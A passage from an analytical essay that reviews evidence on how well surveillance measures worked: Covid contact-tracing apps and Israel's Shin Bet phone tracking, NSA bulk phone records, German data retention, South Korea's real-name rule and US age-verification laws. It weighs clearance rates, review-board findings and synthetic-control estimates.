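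COVIDSafe had cost about A$6.75 million by January 2021, and upkeep added roughly A$100,000 a month. McDonald gives a total of A$8 million. If the remaining states also found nobody new, the government spent about A$400,000 for each additional contact, none of whom was infected.

### Israel's phone tracking

The Israeli system did not require people to install anything. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, keeps a database called the Tool. Phone companies continuously send it the location of every handset. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, the Tool had been collecting records of Israelis' communications for nearly two decades before a newspaper revealed it to the public in 2020.

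When someone tested positive, Israel's Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet the person's name, identity number and phone details. The service looked up where the phone had been in the previous two weeks and searched for other phones that had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of it. Their owners received a text message ordering them to quarantine for 14 days. The tracking worked with old phones as well as smartphones, and nobody could opt out.

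The State Comptroller of Israel, who audits the government, published the results up to 3 August 2020 in *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. The Shin Bet had traced the movements of 43,250 patients and located 499,577 contacts, or between 11 and 12 per patient. Of these contacts, 17,719, or about 3.5%, turned out to be infected. The Shin Bet replied that the rate had since risen to 4.6%, and the ministry calculated a rate of 7.3% for the second period of tracking after removing family members and duplicates.

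These rates are close to the NHS app's 6%. The comparison is rough because the share of contacts who test positive depends on how common the virus is and who gets tested. But there is no sign that tracking every phone in the country made the warnings more accurate. Israel National News, citing the Comptroller's findings, reported that the location records were too imprecise to measure a distance of two metres. The records also couldn't reliably distinguish one floor of a building from another, so the system flagged people who had only been at home above or below a patient.

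About 24% of the contacts that patients named in interviews were infected, compared with 3.5% of those found by phone tracking, and the Comptroller concluded that interviews were considerably more effective. This comparison somewhat understates the value of phone tracking. In interviews, people mostly name their families, who are more likely than strangers to be infected and usually already know about the patient's illness. Only phone records can identify strangers, such as someone who rode the same bus as the patient.

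Later figures from the Health Ministry show a smaller difference. Between July 2020 and about the end of the year, phone tracking sent 950,000 people into quarantine, of whom 46,000 (4.8%) were infected, while ordinary tracing sent about 900,000, of whom 63,000 (7.0%) were infected. These figures appear in *Israel's coronavirus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms*, an Associated Press story published in the Deccan Herald. In the same story, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, disputed them, saying her own analysis of official data showed that the Shin Bet had identified far fewer infected people.

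### Cases that only the phone tracking found

A method with many false alarms can still find people whom nothing else would, so precision alone doesn't show whether the programme was useful. A Health Ministry report credited the Shin Bet with finding at least 4,089 such cases by 10 May 2020. Interviews had found 4,688 cases, mostly close relatives of patients. Kabir (2020) published these figures from a copy of the report in *Spy Agency's Phone Surveillance Detected a Third of Israel's Covid-19 Cases*.

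The "third" in his title, which comes from the ministry, looks too high. 4,089 is about a third of the 11,889 patients on whom the Shin Bet supplied information, but only about a quarter of the 16,587 the ministry had asked about. A quarter is still a much larger unique contribution than COVIDSafe's, and it is the best evidence in any of the three countries that intrusive tracing found people whom a milder method missed.

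But the milder method, interviewing patients, was understaffed and slow. In September 2020 Israel had one contact tracer for every 9,000 people, compared with one for 4,000 in Germany and one for 2,200 in England, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*. The Comptroller's staff examined 76 Jerusalem case files from that June and July and found that about 64% of the interviews had begun four or more days after the positive test. Phone tracking looked valuable partly because the government had hired too few contact tracers.

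The army took over much of the interviewing in August. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) records about 3,000 interviewers by November. From then until April 2021, it reports, interviews typically started within 5 to 12 hours of a positive result. The Shin Bet's share of detected patients fell to 10% by December, and the service cited the improved interviews when it announced that it would phase out phone tracing, according to Israel Hayom's *Shin Bet to phase out corona patients' phone tracing* (2020). Better interviews may not explain the whole fall. Some Israelis had stopped using phones in public that were registered in their names, to avoid being sent into quarantine by the system, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel to halt sweeping COVID-19 cellphone surveillance* (2020).

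Even the 4,089 are people detected, not infections prevented. Some of them would have developed symptoms and stayed at home anyway, and others had probably infected their families before the text message came. Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, claimed that the tracking had saved more than 500,000 lives but did not explain the figure, according to The Times of Israel's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance to those who won't cooperate*. Israel had then recorded 5,758 deaths among 778,172 cases. At that death rate, his figure can't be right, because saving 500,000 lives would mean preventing about 68 million infections in a country of 9 million people.

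In 2021, after the programme had been running on and off for about a year, the Comptroller was still recommending that the ministry and the Shin Bet analyse how many contacts and cases each method had found, and how those numbers changed with the infection rate.

### Wrong quarantines and the Supreme Court

At a positive rate of 4.8%, about 904,000 of the 950,000 people quarantined because of phone tracking in the second half of 2020 never tested positive. Real contacts can escape infection, so the mistaken orders were only those given to people who had not been near a patient. In July and August 2020 the ministry accepted 62% of objections to quarantine orders of any kind and rejected 13%. People with good grounds are more likely to object, so 62% overstates the error rate.

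Estimates of the total vary widely. Altshuler put it at 100,000 or more. Supreme Court Justice Isaac Amit spoke of almost 400,000, or 1.2 million lost workdays if each person needed three days to get released, as quoted in All Israel News' *Abuse of power?*. His figure may be an extrapolation. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that officials or judges had found about 40% of messages unjustified "upon examination", and 40% of 950,000 is 380,000. If they mainly examined messages that people had contested, 380,000 is too high.

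On 1 March 2021 Israel's Supreme Court ruled, by six judges to one, that the government could no longer use phone tracking on everyone. The Court left the law in place, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, published by Israel's mission in Geneva. The Court objected that ministers had repeatedly renewed the authorisation without clear criteria, and had not taken account of the larger interviewing staff, the vaccination campaign or the possibility of a civilian alternative. The judges also considered human tracers more effective than phone tracking, according to Michigan Public (2021).

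From 14 March the Shin Bet could track only patients who refused to cooperate with interviewers or name their contacts. About 4,500 of the 720,000 people who tested positive between September 2020 and mid-April 2021 had not cooperated, so the new rule would have exempted more than 99% of them. Parliament then ended the programme (Ravia and Hammer, 2021, *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking*).

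The tracking returned within the year, when the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021. The government authorised it by emergency regulation, then dropped it five days later for lack of support in parliament. The Israel Democracy Institute describes both episodes as purpose creep, or function creep, because phone companies had handed over the records for national security and the government used them for contact tracing. The first searches, around 8 March 2020, had no legal basis. The Institute also argues that having the Tool available made the government less inclined to develop a civilian replacement.

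The Shin Bet took precautions, such as keeping the health data on separate servers, giving only a few dozen employees access to the information from the ministry, and deleting data after 7 days at first and later after 14. The Comptroller nevertheless found four breaches of the rules. In one, researchers at the service studied anonymous phone data from people who had been in an area with many infections but had no symptoms and had met no patient. The service's lawyers stopped the work when they learned of it.

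### TraceTogether and the police

In Singapore, data moved in the opposite direction, from public health to law enforcement. The government launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and later handed out Bluetooth tokens to people who could not or did not want to use a phone. Like COVIDSafe, TraceTogether had a centralised design. By January 2021, about 78% of residents had the app or a token. If users and non-users mixed at random, both people would have had one in about 61% of meetings, compared with 8% for the NHS app.

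Singapore had very few local infections by late 2020, which made it hard to measure what a centralised app could do, even with such high uptake. There is also little published evidence on the app's accuracy. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* describes a test in which 18 hospital doctors used TraceTogether for ten days in May 2020. The app detected none of the contacts shown in medical records, while wearable tracking tags detected 97%. The test was tiny and used an early version, so it is weak evidence about the app and tokens that most residents had a year later.

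Singapore's ministers had assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them demand any data. The government then confirmed that the police had already done so in a murder case. In February Parliament passed a law that limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, kidnapping and crimes in which the victim was killed or badly hurt. The law still authorised a use that ministers had earlier ruled out.

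Many Singaporeans were angry, but it is hard to tell whether they used the system less. Enrolment kept rising after the disclosure, but the government had already announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter many public places, and it enforced this from May 2021. Someone who no longer trusted the assurances would still have needed the app or a token to enter a shopping mall. A better measure of trust would be how many people switched off Bluetooth or carried the token only when they needed it for entry.

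### Did strict privacy make the apps less effective?

White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Privacy versus Public Health?*, argued that governments had given up public health benefits by choosing decentralised apps. People can pass on the coronavirus before they feel ill, so an app that waits for a laboratory result warns contacts too late. Users should therefore be able to report symptoms without waiting for a test. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so the system would need a way to release people quarantined because of them. A central server that gives each user a permanent pseudonym can do this. If a user reports a cough and none of her contacts fall ill in the following days, the cough probably had another cause, and the server can release her contacts. A decentralised app can't follow contacts over time in this way.

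White and van Basshuysen also denied that decentralised apps are safe by design. These apps publish the codes of infected users, so a technically skilled neighbour who has recorded a user's codes can find out that the user is infected. A centralised app's server could expose a map of who met whom. White and van Basshuysen doubted that this was clearly worse, citing a survey in which users worried more about the weaknesses of decentralised apps. They also thought it much less likely, since it would probably require a malicious government that stored additional information. Considering public health as well, they judged that the centralised design carried less overall risk.

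Singapore is a problem for the last step. The police there could use contact-tracing data under a general power they already had, without malice or secret records. White and van Basshuysen did say that a central system needs a law against other uses and courts willing to enforce it. But Singapore passed its law after the police had used the data, and the law allows some of the uses that White and van Basshuysen wanted to exclude.

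The three cases don't test White and van Basshuysen's main claim, which is about speed. COVIDSafe, TraceTogether and the Israeli tracking all started from a confirmed infection, so none of them used central data to send earlier warnings. White and van Basshuysen also wrote that Australia and Singapore had switched to decentralised apps, but both countries kept their central databases.

COVIDSafe's failure is also weak evidence against central storage, because much of its trouble on iPhones may have come from Apple and Google's decision to give full Bluetooth access only to decentralised apps. Norway's first app suggests that central collection could work better. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, analysed millions of contacts the app had recorded among 12.5% of the adult population. They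 put its technical efficacy at 80% and estimated that manual tracers could not have identified at least 11% of the close contacts it discovered. That unique contribution is far larger than in New South Wales, though it consists of contacts and rests on an inference about what manual tracers would have missed.

Privacy advocates rejected the trade-off between privacy and public health. *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020) describes their view that good design can protect both, and that location tracking is more intrusive and less precise than Bluetooth. Israel's experience supports the claim about precision. Advocates also expected people to avoid apps they did not trust, and an app finds few contacts if few people use it.

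Israel's Health Ministry ran a voluntary, privacy-preserving app called HaMagen alongside the Shin Bet's tracking. For *How mass surveillance can crowd out installations of COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, Toch and Ayalon (2021) surveyed 519 Israelis in May 2020. People who worried about the app's privacy were less likely to have installed it, and so, more surprisingly, were people who approved of the mass surveillance. For each additional point on a scale of how useful people thought the surveillance was, the odds of having installed HaMagen were 45% lower (95% confidence interval 20% to 63%), after adjusting for people's opinion of the app, trust in the authorities and demographic differences.

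One explanation is that people who believed the Shin Bet was already tracing everybody saw no reason to drain their batteries by running HaMagen. If so, the intrusive system reduced use of the milder one by making it seem redundant, without frightening anyone. But the survey found a correlation within a single country where every respondent lived under the same surveillance, so it can't show how many people would have installed HaMagen without the Shin Bet's tracing. In August 2020 the app had about 900,000 users, or 16% of the country's smartphones, and in one week slightly more people removed it than downloaded it.

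Uptake across the countries didn't follow intrusiveness either. Singapore and Australia both used centralised apps of similar design, but Singapore had the highest uptake and Australia's was low. Singapore also handed out tokens and made people show them when entering venues, which probably affected uptake more than where the records were stored.

So the advocates are right that more data did not mean more accurate warnings, at least in Israel. Nobody in these three countries ran a fast centralised app, so White and van Basshuysen may still be right that one would have worked better than the decentralised apps. It is even harder to say how many infections each system prevented. Israel's tracking covered the whole country from the start, which left no untracked towns for comparison. The government did suspend the tracking from 8 June to 1 July 2020, and infections surged, but it had also been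 reopening the economy. Infections fell steeply after the Court restricted the tracking in March 2021, but by then more than half the population had received a first dose of vaccine.

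## Phone records kept in bulk: what reviewers found in the United States and Germany

Terrorists and fraudsters try to stay hidden, and investigators often learn whom they should have been watching when it is too late to start. The argument for logging phone calls or chatbot conversations is that once the police have a suspect, they can look up what he did in the months before.

The United States and Germany have both stored the phone records of most of their people for this purpose, and reviewers in both countries tried to find out what this had achieved. The American reviewers went through individual cases, while the German researchers relied more on crime statistics, comparing years with and without the records.

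### What the NSA collected

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, collected the records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. A special court approved the programme and renewed its order about every 90 days. The chairman of the programme's official reviewers explained in The Washington Times (2014) that the agency could obtain both phone numbers, the time and the duration of calls by virtually all Americans, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

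Analysts had to start each search from a number they suspected was linked to terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each number had 50 contacts and none overlapped, the three steps would reach 50, then 2,500, then 125,000 numbers. In 2012 the NSA started searches from only about 300 numbers, so nearly all the records it held were of people nobody suspected of anything.

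### The claim of 54 disrupted plots

Soon after the leak, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots, according to *NSA Chief*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's news service. He later put the number at 54. According to the Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*, he counted 42 disrupted plots and 12 people identified as supporters of terrorist groups. Only 13 of the 54 cases had a link to the United States. The other 41 were in Europe, Asia and Africa, and records of American calls could have shown little about them beyond the lack of an American connection.

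The 54 cases also covered two NSA programmes: the bulk collection of phone records, and the collection of emails and calls of foreigners abroad. One success that the FBI's deputy director described to Congress was stopping a plot to bomb the New York subway, which the government did with the help of emails intercepted from a terrorist in Pakistan. That case supports reading a known terrorist's messages, but it doesn't show a need to store everybody's phone records.

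The full list of cases was classified. ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* found that the agency had publicly identified only one case in which its surveillance played a dominant role, that of a San Diego man who had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia. At a Senate hearing in October 2013, Alexander conceded that the phone database had foiled only one or perhaps two plots (The Washington Times, 2013).

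### The case-by-case review

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with members from both parties, then examined the programme and published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board's five members received classified briefings and documents and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. They also let the intelligence agencies check a draft of the effectiveness analysis for factual errors.

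A search of phone records can help an investigation without stopping an attack, so the board considered several kinds of value. The records might confirm something investigators already knew, add a detail about a known suspect, or produce a new lead, such as an unknown accomplice. They might also help an agency decide which leads to follow first, or show that a suspect abroad had no contacts in the United States. Only a few kinds of help, such as discovering an unknown plot, resemble what people imagine when they hear "54 plots disrupted".

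PCLOB found that the programme had helped mainly by supplying further contacts of people already under suspicion and by showing that foreign plots had no American link. These contacts largely duplicated what the FBI was already finding. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation" (quoted in Leahy, 2014). It also knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

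According to the findings quoted by Common Dreams (2014), the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect in seven years, and he was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him without the NSA. It recommended closing the programme, which it also thought lacked a sound legal basis. Two of the five members disagreed.

I find this much more informative than the claim of 54 or the later concession of one or two, because the reviewers asked what else the investigators had known in each case. The reviewers relied on the agencies to identify the successes. But the agencies were defending the programme and had good reason to offer their best cases, so the selection probably made the programme look better than it was.

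The agencies had no regular method for making such judgements themselves. Techdirt's *Privacy Board Says NSA Doesn't Know How Effective Its Collection Programs Are* (2015) reported that a year later they still had not acted on a recommendation to develop one. The board warned that without such assessments, policymakers and courts could not properly weigh a programme's value against its intrusion on privacy.

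### The successor programme

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA asked them for those within two steps of a particular suspect number. The agency still received about 1.1 billion records between 2016 and 2018, counting duplicates. PCLOB reported in its 2020 review of the new programme that the records for 2018 alone covered more than 19 million phone numbers.

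The programme cost more than $100 million over three years and had recurring data errors, according to PCLOB. It led to 15 intelligence reports. The FBI told PCLOB that these were largely redundant and that it had only twice received information it did not already have. In one case the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, and in the other it opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

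That is about $50 million for each piece of new information. It is hard to improve on this measure of unique contribution, because the agency that received the reports compared them with what it already had. But the measure doesn't show what the new investigation achieved, and it leaves out the value of confirming a suspicion.

The board's chairman noted in *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* that the NSA had suspended the programme and decommissioned the equipment by the time the board finished its review. Some members pointed out in a separate statement that technology had changed since the original programme, and that following chains of contacts can still be valuable. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence about phone records in those years than about records in general.

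### Germany with and without retention

From the start of 2008, German law required phone and internet companies to store their customers' traffic data for six months. These data show who contacted whom and when, and roughly where a mobile phone was, but not the content of calls or messages. They can also link an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to a customer. On 2 March 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the requirement, and companies went back to keeping only what they needed for billing and other business purposes.

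In a study for the Federal Office of Justice, the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg examined whether the end of retention had left gaps in the protection of the public (Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues, 2011, *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung?*). The researchers looked at clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes for which the police identify a suspect, from 1987 to 2010, and interviewed police officers, prosecutors and judges.

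If the stored data had helped police solve many crimes, clearance rates should have risen when retention began in 2008 and fallen again when it ended in 2010. Albrecht and colleagues found no such pattern in any type of crime they examined, including murder, stalking, computer fraud and the distribution of child abuse images. The clearance rate for robberies of banks and post offices was highest in 2007, before retention began, then fell in 2008 and 2009 and rose again in 2010. I doubt that retention caused the decline, because the rate had fluctuated before. The example mainly shows how easily ordinary variation could hide a small effect.

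The statistics are more useful for refuting large claims. In the German debate, supporters of retention argued that electronic traces were the only evidence in 80% of the 38,000 computer and internet crimes recorded in 2008. That would mean about 30,000 cases depended on stored data, so clearance rates for such crimes should have jumped when retention began, but they didn't.

Albrecht and colleagues also compared Germany with Switzerland, which had required retention for about ten years. Some of the clearance rates for 2009 were:

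| Crime | Switzerland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | 33.3% | 34.8% |
| Pornography offences | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Threats | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Extortion | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Robbery | 36.9% | 52.6% |
| Homicide | 88.1% | 96.7% |

Despite their long experience with retention, the Swiss police clearly did not have higher clearance rates than the German police. But the two countries define and count crimes differently, and German companies were also storing traffic data in 2009, so the table can't show what happens without retention. I would give it little weight.

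### Why the German study could have missed a benefit

Stored data are relevant to so few crimes that even a real benefit can be too small to notice in overall clearance rates. The police in Lower Saxony counted 454 crimes between July and early November 2010 for which they had needed traffic data. They said they could not solve 409 of these, or could solve them only in part. Albrecht and colleagues estimated that the state recorded about 210,000 crimes in that period, of which 84,000 went unsolved. If stored data had allowed the police to solve all 409, the overall clearance rate would have been 60.2% instead of 60.0%.

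The researchers took this as a sign that the missing data made no significant difference to public safety. I think that goes too far. By their own extrapolation, the police would have needed retained data in about 13,000 cases a year across Germany, and the national average would be little comfort to a victim of one of those crimes. But the Lower Saxony police did not publish how they had counted the cases or which crimes were involved, and they could not know whether the missing data would have identified anyone.

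In *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, a summary for a parliamentary committee, Albrecht (2012) acknowledged that only a drastic fall in clearance rates would have been visible. He also said that a controlled experiment, or a comparison with a control group, was impossible. The court's ruling had applied to the whole country at once, so, as with Israel's phone tracking, there were no unaffected areas to compare.

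The difference between the two periods was also smaller than it sounds. An interim court order had restricted the use of the retained data before the final ruling. After the ruling, some companies still kept callers' phone numbers for up to 180 days, while others deleted them after seven. IP addresses were typically kept for only a few days. The study was therefore comparing six months of records with varying, mostly shorter periods, and 2010 included two months of the old system.

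The police officers the researchers interviewed gave a very different account from the statistics. They considered older traffic data indispensable, particularly for internet crime, and knew of no good substitute. They mentioned at least two cases in which they had allegedly failed to avert a danger to someone's life because a company refused to provide location or other traffic data. They also said they had begun to use more wiretaps. Traffic data had helped them decide whose calls were worth listening to, and without it they might have to listen to more people. If this happened often, ending retention may have left some suspects with less privacy overall.

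Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office had collected examples of investigations that suffered from missing data, including five homicides in Germany. Albrecht reported that three of the homicides had led to convictions within a year. In the fourth, the police had been able to use retained data and still had not solved the crime. The researchers could not trace the fifth. They relied largely on press coverage of the investigations and trials, so their check was less thorough than the American one, but it was enough to show that the examples were poor.

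The European Commission had even less evidence when it evaluated retention across the European Union in 2011. It relied partly on how often police requested traffic data as a sign that the data were useful, although officers may request data routinely and the Commission's figures did not separate retained data from ordinary billing records. Albrecht and colleagues pointed out that the national answers differed widely. The Netherlands reported that older traffic data had been decisive in 24 judgments over about half a year, or roughly 0.04% of convictions, while British agencies said that retained data were necessary in most if not all successful cases.

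The magazine *Der Spiegel* suggested that the researchers had written the Freiburg study to suit the justice ministry, and the Max-Planck-Institut (2012) denied this. The dispute over retention has continued. In January 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's association of computer scientists, opposed a new draft law on storing IP addresses, arguing in part that police already solve a large share of some online crimes without such a law. That is a reason to expect a modest benefit, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining cases the addresses would solve.

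### Insurance, speed and secret successes

Rachel Brand, one of the two members who voted against ending the American programme, argued in a statement attached to the PCLOB report that a preventive programme can be justified without proof that it has already stopped an attack. She argued that its value might become clear only during the next large plot, when analysts could quickly search the records of several phone companies. On this view, the records are like insurance, which can be worth having even if it is never used.

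The arithmetic partly supports her. A programme that stopped one attack every ten years on average would have about a 50% chance of stopping none in seven years. Seven years without a foiled attack is therefore weak evidence that the programme could never foil one.

But if searching everyone's records could expose the next major plot, I would expect it to have also turned up a fair number of unknown accomplices and supporters in ordinary investigations. The board looked for these too and found one doubtful example. The September 11 attacks don't support the insurance argument much either, although Alexander suggested that the programmes might have prevented them. Officials knew before the attacks that two of the hijackers were in the country, and New America, a think tank, concluded that the main problem was a failure to understand and share existing information.

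Researchers can't measure how valuable the records would be in a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But they can test parts of the argument for keeping them by checking which records investigators needed in serious past cases, how old those records were, and whether a phone company would still have had them. Albrecht reported that most requests in Germany were for fairly recent data. This suggests that the first few weeks of storage provide much of the benefit, though complex fraud may come to light only months later.

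A milder method, which Germans call "quick freeze", is for the police to ask a company to preserve one suspect's data before it deletes them. The investigators in the Freiburg study rejected this as a replacement because it cannot recover data that have already been deleted. That objection is valid, but only for cases in which the data are gone. In one of the Commission's examples, the shooting of a Hells Angels member on an English motorway, Albrecht and colleagues found that the police were at the scene at once and could have requested the phone data immediately.

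Some German companies kept IP addresses for two days and others for up to 90, which offered a way to count those cases. Researchers could have taken similar crimes and compared how often the police found a suspect, depending on which company had provided the connection. Some investigators suspected that criminals who understood the system chose companies that deleted quickly, so the comparison would work best for people who had not planned ahead. The Institute did begin a related survey in 2011, in which prosecutors in three states answered questions about every case they closed over two months, including those in which they had not requested data.

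Speed is easier to measure. An agency can record how long a query to the central database takes and how long the phone companies take to answer the same query. It also has to record whether the delay mattered, because saving two days matters a great deal when an attack is planned for tomorrow but very little in a fraud case that will take a year. The American programme may well have saved time, but PCLOB found no case involving a threat to the United States in which speed, or any other advantage of the records, changed the outcome.

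Ruling people out is probably the most underrated benefit of bulk phone records. If a search shows that a suspect abroad has no contacts in the United States, investigators can turn to something else, and an innocent person may avoid a house search. Agencies could count how many leads they closed this way, how many hours they saved, and how often a closed lead turned out to be real. The last number matters because a search of incomplete records can miss real contacts. The NSA's order covered only certain phone companies, and a careful plotter could avoid using the phone. PCLOB accepted that the programme had helped to rule out American links, but doubted that this justified collecting phone records in bulk.

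Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. New America worked from court records and press reports, and found three plots in which the NSA seemed to have played a part that the government had never publicly claimed, though it was unclear whether bulk collection was involved. There may be others. But secrecy is only a weak objection to the board's findings, because its members had security clearances and the agencies could show them successes they could not publish.

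## Identity checks on websites: South Korea's real-name rule and age checks for pornography

An identity check stops people before they can use a website, whereas the NSA could record a phone call without the caller doing anything. Some of them then go to a site without one. The first site's operator can count the visitors it lost but can't see what they did next.

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required people to prove their identity before commenting on large websites. American states began requiring age checks on pornography sites in 2023, and 25 of them had such laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Britain's main age-check requirement took effect in July 2025. Researchers have measured what happened on the regulated sites in all three countries, and in the United States and Britain they have also tried to find out where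 people went instead.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea's real-name rule began with a 2004 law that made people submit their resident registration number, a national identification number, before posting on election-related websites, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. In 2007 the government extended the rule to other large sites after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*.

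At first the rule covered portals with at least 300,000 users a day and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The Constitutional Court of Korea later explained that most sites relied on credit-rating agencies to confirm a user's identity from details such as their name and registration number. The user could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the verification data until six months after the post came down, so if nobody deleted the post, the site might keep the data indefinitely.

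The rule let people write whatever they liked. It was meant to work by deterrence, because users would be more careful if they knew that the police or a victim's lawyer could find them.

### Malicious comments before and after the rule

A study by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9% after the rule took effect, according to Poynter (2012). But this before-and-after comparison doesn't establish the rule's effect, because comments might have become nastier without it.

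Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012) came closer to having a baseline. They collected about two million posts from the political forum of a large portal, where people wrote under nicknames, and a smaller set from a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names. They counted the posts that contained any of 34 swear words and compared the 60 days before the real-name rule with the 60 days after it. They made the same comparison for similar dates in 2006, when there was no rule.

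On the nickname forum, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.2% to 3.7%, whereas over the same weeks in 2006 it had risen from 6.0% to 6.7%. On the newspaper forum, the share stayed at 4.7%. This fits with the rule having caused the change, because people there were not anonymous before the rule.

Most of the improvement came from the most active users. People who posted more than 15 times a month wrote about three quarters of all posts, and the share of their posts containing swear words halved, from 2.1% to 1.0%. Among people who posted once a month, the share fell only from 19.0% to 16.1%.

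Over six months, the overall share of posts with swear words fell further, from 5.6% to 3.3%. But the number of such posts rose after the rule, from about 1,025 a month to about 1,351, because the forum had become more than twice as busy. A presidential election that December probably attracted many new posters.

Cho and Kim also checked whether individual users changed their behavior. Of the users who had sworn in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% in 2006. This measure is crude because someone who went from ten offensive posts to one would count as unchanged. Cho and Kim report that occasional posters improved and heavy posters got worse, but their equation compares each group in 2007 with the average user in 2006. Heavy posters have more opportunities to swear again in any year, so this result is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

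Most large Korean sites already verified users' identities at sign-up before 2007, so the rule mainly made people more aware that they were traceable, and that awareness may fade. Li and Hui studied 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums around the introduction of a real-name rule in June 2017, and found that piracy fell very briefly and then rose above its earlier level. But the Chinese evidence is mixed. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two investment platforms that adopted verification at different times, and reports that information quality improved on the one that verified its users first.

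### The 2011 breach and the court's ruling

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate, a portal, and Cyworld, a social network, both run by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers.

The real-name rule did not necessarily cause this theft. Large sites had been asking for registration numbers before the rule existed, so Nate would probably have held much of this data anyway. But the rule probably increased the amount of identity data that hackers could steal, because it required sites to keep verification data for as long as a post stayed up and extended that duty to more than a hundred additional sites.

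The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule on 23 August 2012. Among its drawbacks, the judges listed the risks that the data would leak and that law enforcement agencies would use it for other purposes. They also thought milder methods would be enough, since the police could trace most offenders through IP addresses and websites could remove or temporarily block illegal posts. A determined offender could get past the identity check with someone else's name and number, or past an IP search with someone else's computer.

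The Court also objected that the rule burdened nearly everyone to deal with a few abusers. The rule kept out foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number, and it probably discouraged lawful comments from people who weren't sure what was illegal. Cho and Kim's data are ambiguous on this last point. Postings on the nickname forum fell by about 10% in the first 60 days but recovered strongly within six months.

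The judges doubted that the rule achieved much. The regulator's own research had found no significant fall in defamatory posts, and users could move to foreign websites. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). The Court gave no figures for how many users moved. Cho and Kim looked only at forums that the rule covered, so if a user took his insults to Twitter, their data would have shown fewer insults.

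The ruling left some identity checks in place. In 2022 the Court upheld those on the message boards of public institutions by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### A synthetic Louisiana

The American laws are easier to evaluate because they took effect at different times in different states. The first, Louisiana's, took effect on 1 January 2023 and requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is pornographic. Pornhub, the most popular such site, introduced checks in Louisiana but blocked visitors from nearly all the states that passed similar laws later. Its largest rival, XVideos, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the state laws.

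*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google searches to estimate the effects of age-verification laws. This required estimating how many people in Louisiana would have searched for Pornhub without the law. The previous year's searches are a poor guide because habits change, and no other state is quite like Louisiana.

The synthetic control method builds a comparison state out of several real ones. A program looks for the weighted average of states without the law that best matches Louisiana's weekly searches over the year before the law. For Pornhub, the best mixture was about 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, with small amounts of a few others. If this synthetic Louisiana follows the real one closely for a year, and they separate when the law takes effect, the gap is the estimated effect:

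*effect = average, over the weeks after the law, of (searches in Louisiana − searches in synthetic Louisiana)*

Google reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest week. After the law, searches for Pornhub in Louisiana were about 35 points lower than in the synthetic state, and searches for XVideos were about 24 points higher.

Lang and colleagues then used a more general version of the method, which can handle many states that adopt a law at different times. They preregistered the study, publishing their predictions and code in advance. They repeated the analysis 800 times for each search term, using different dates, methods and groups of states.

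| Search term | Change over the three months after the law | Estimates in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | 98% |
| XVideos | +48.1% | 98.6% |
| VPN | +23.6% | 80.9% |
| Porn | +4.3% | 100% |

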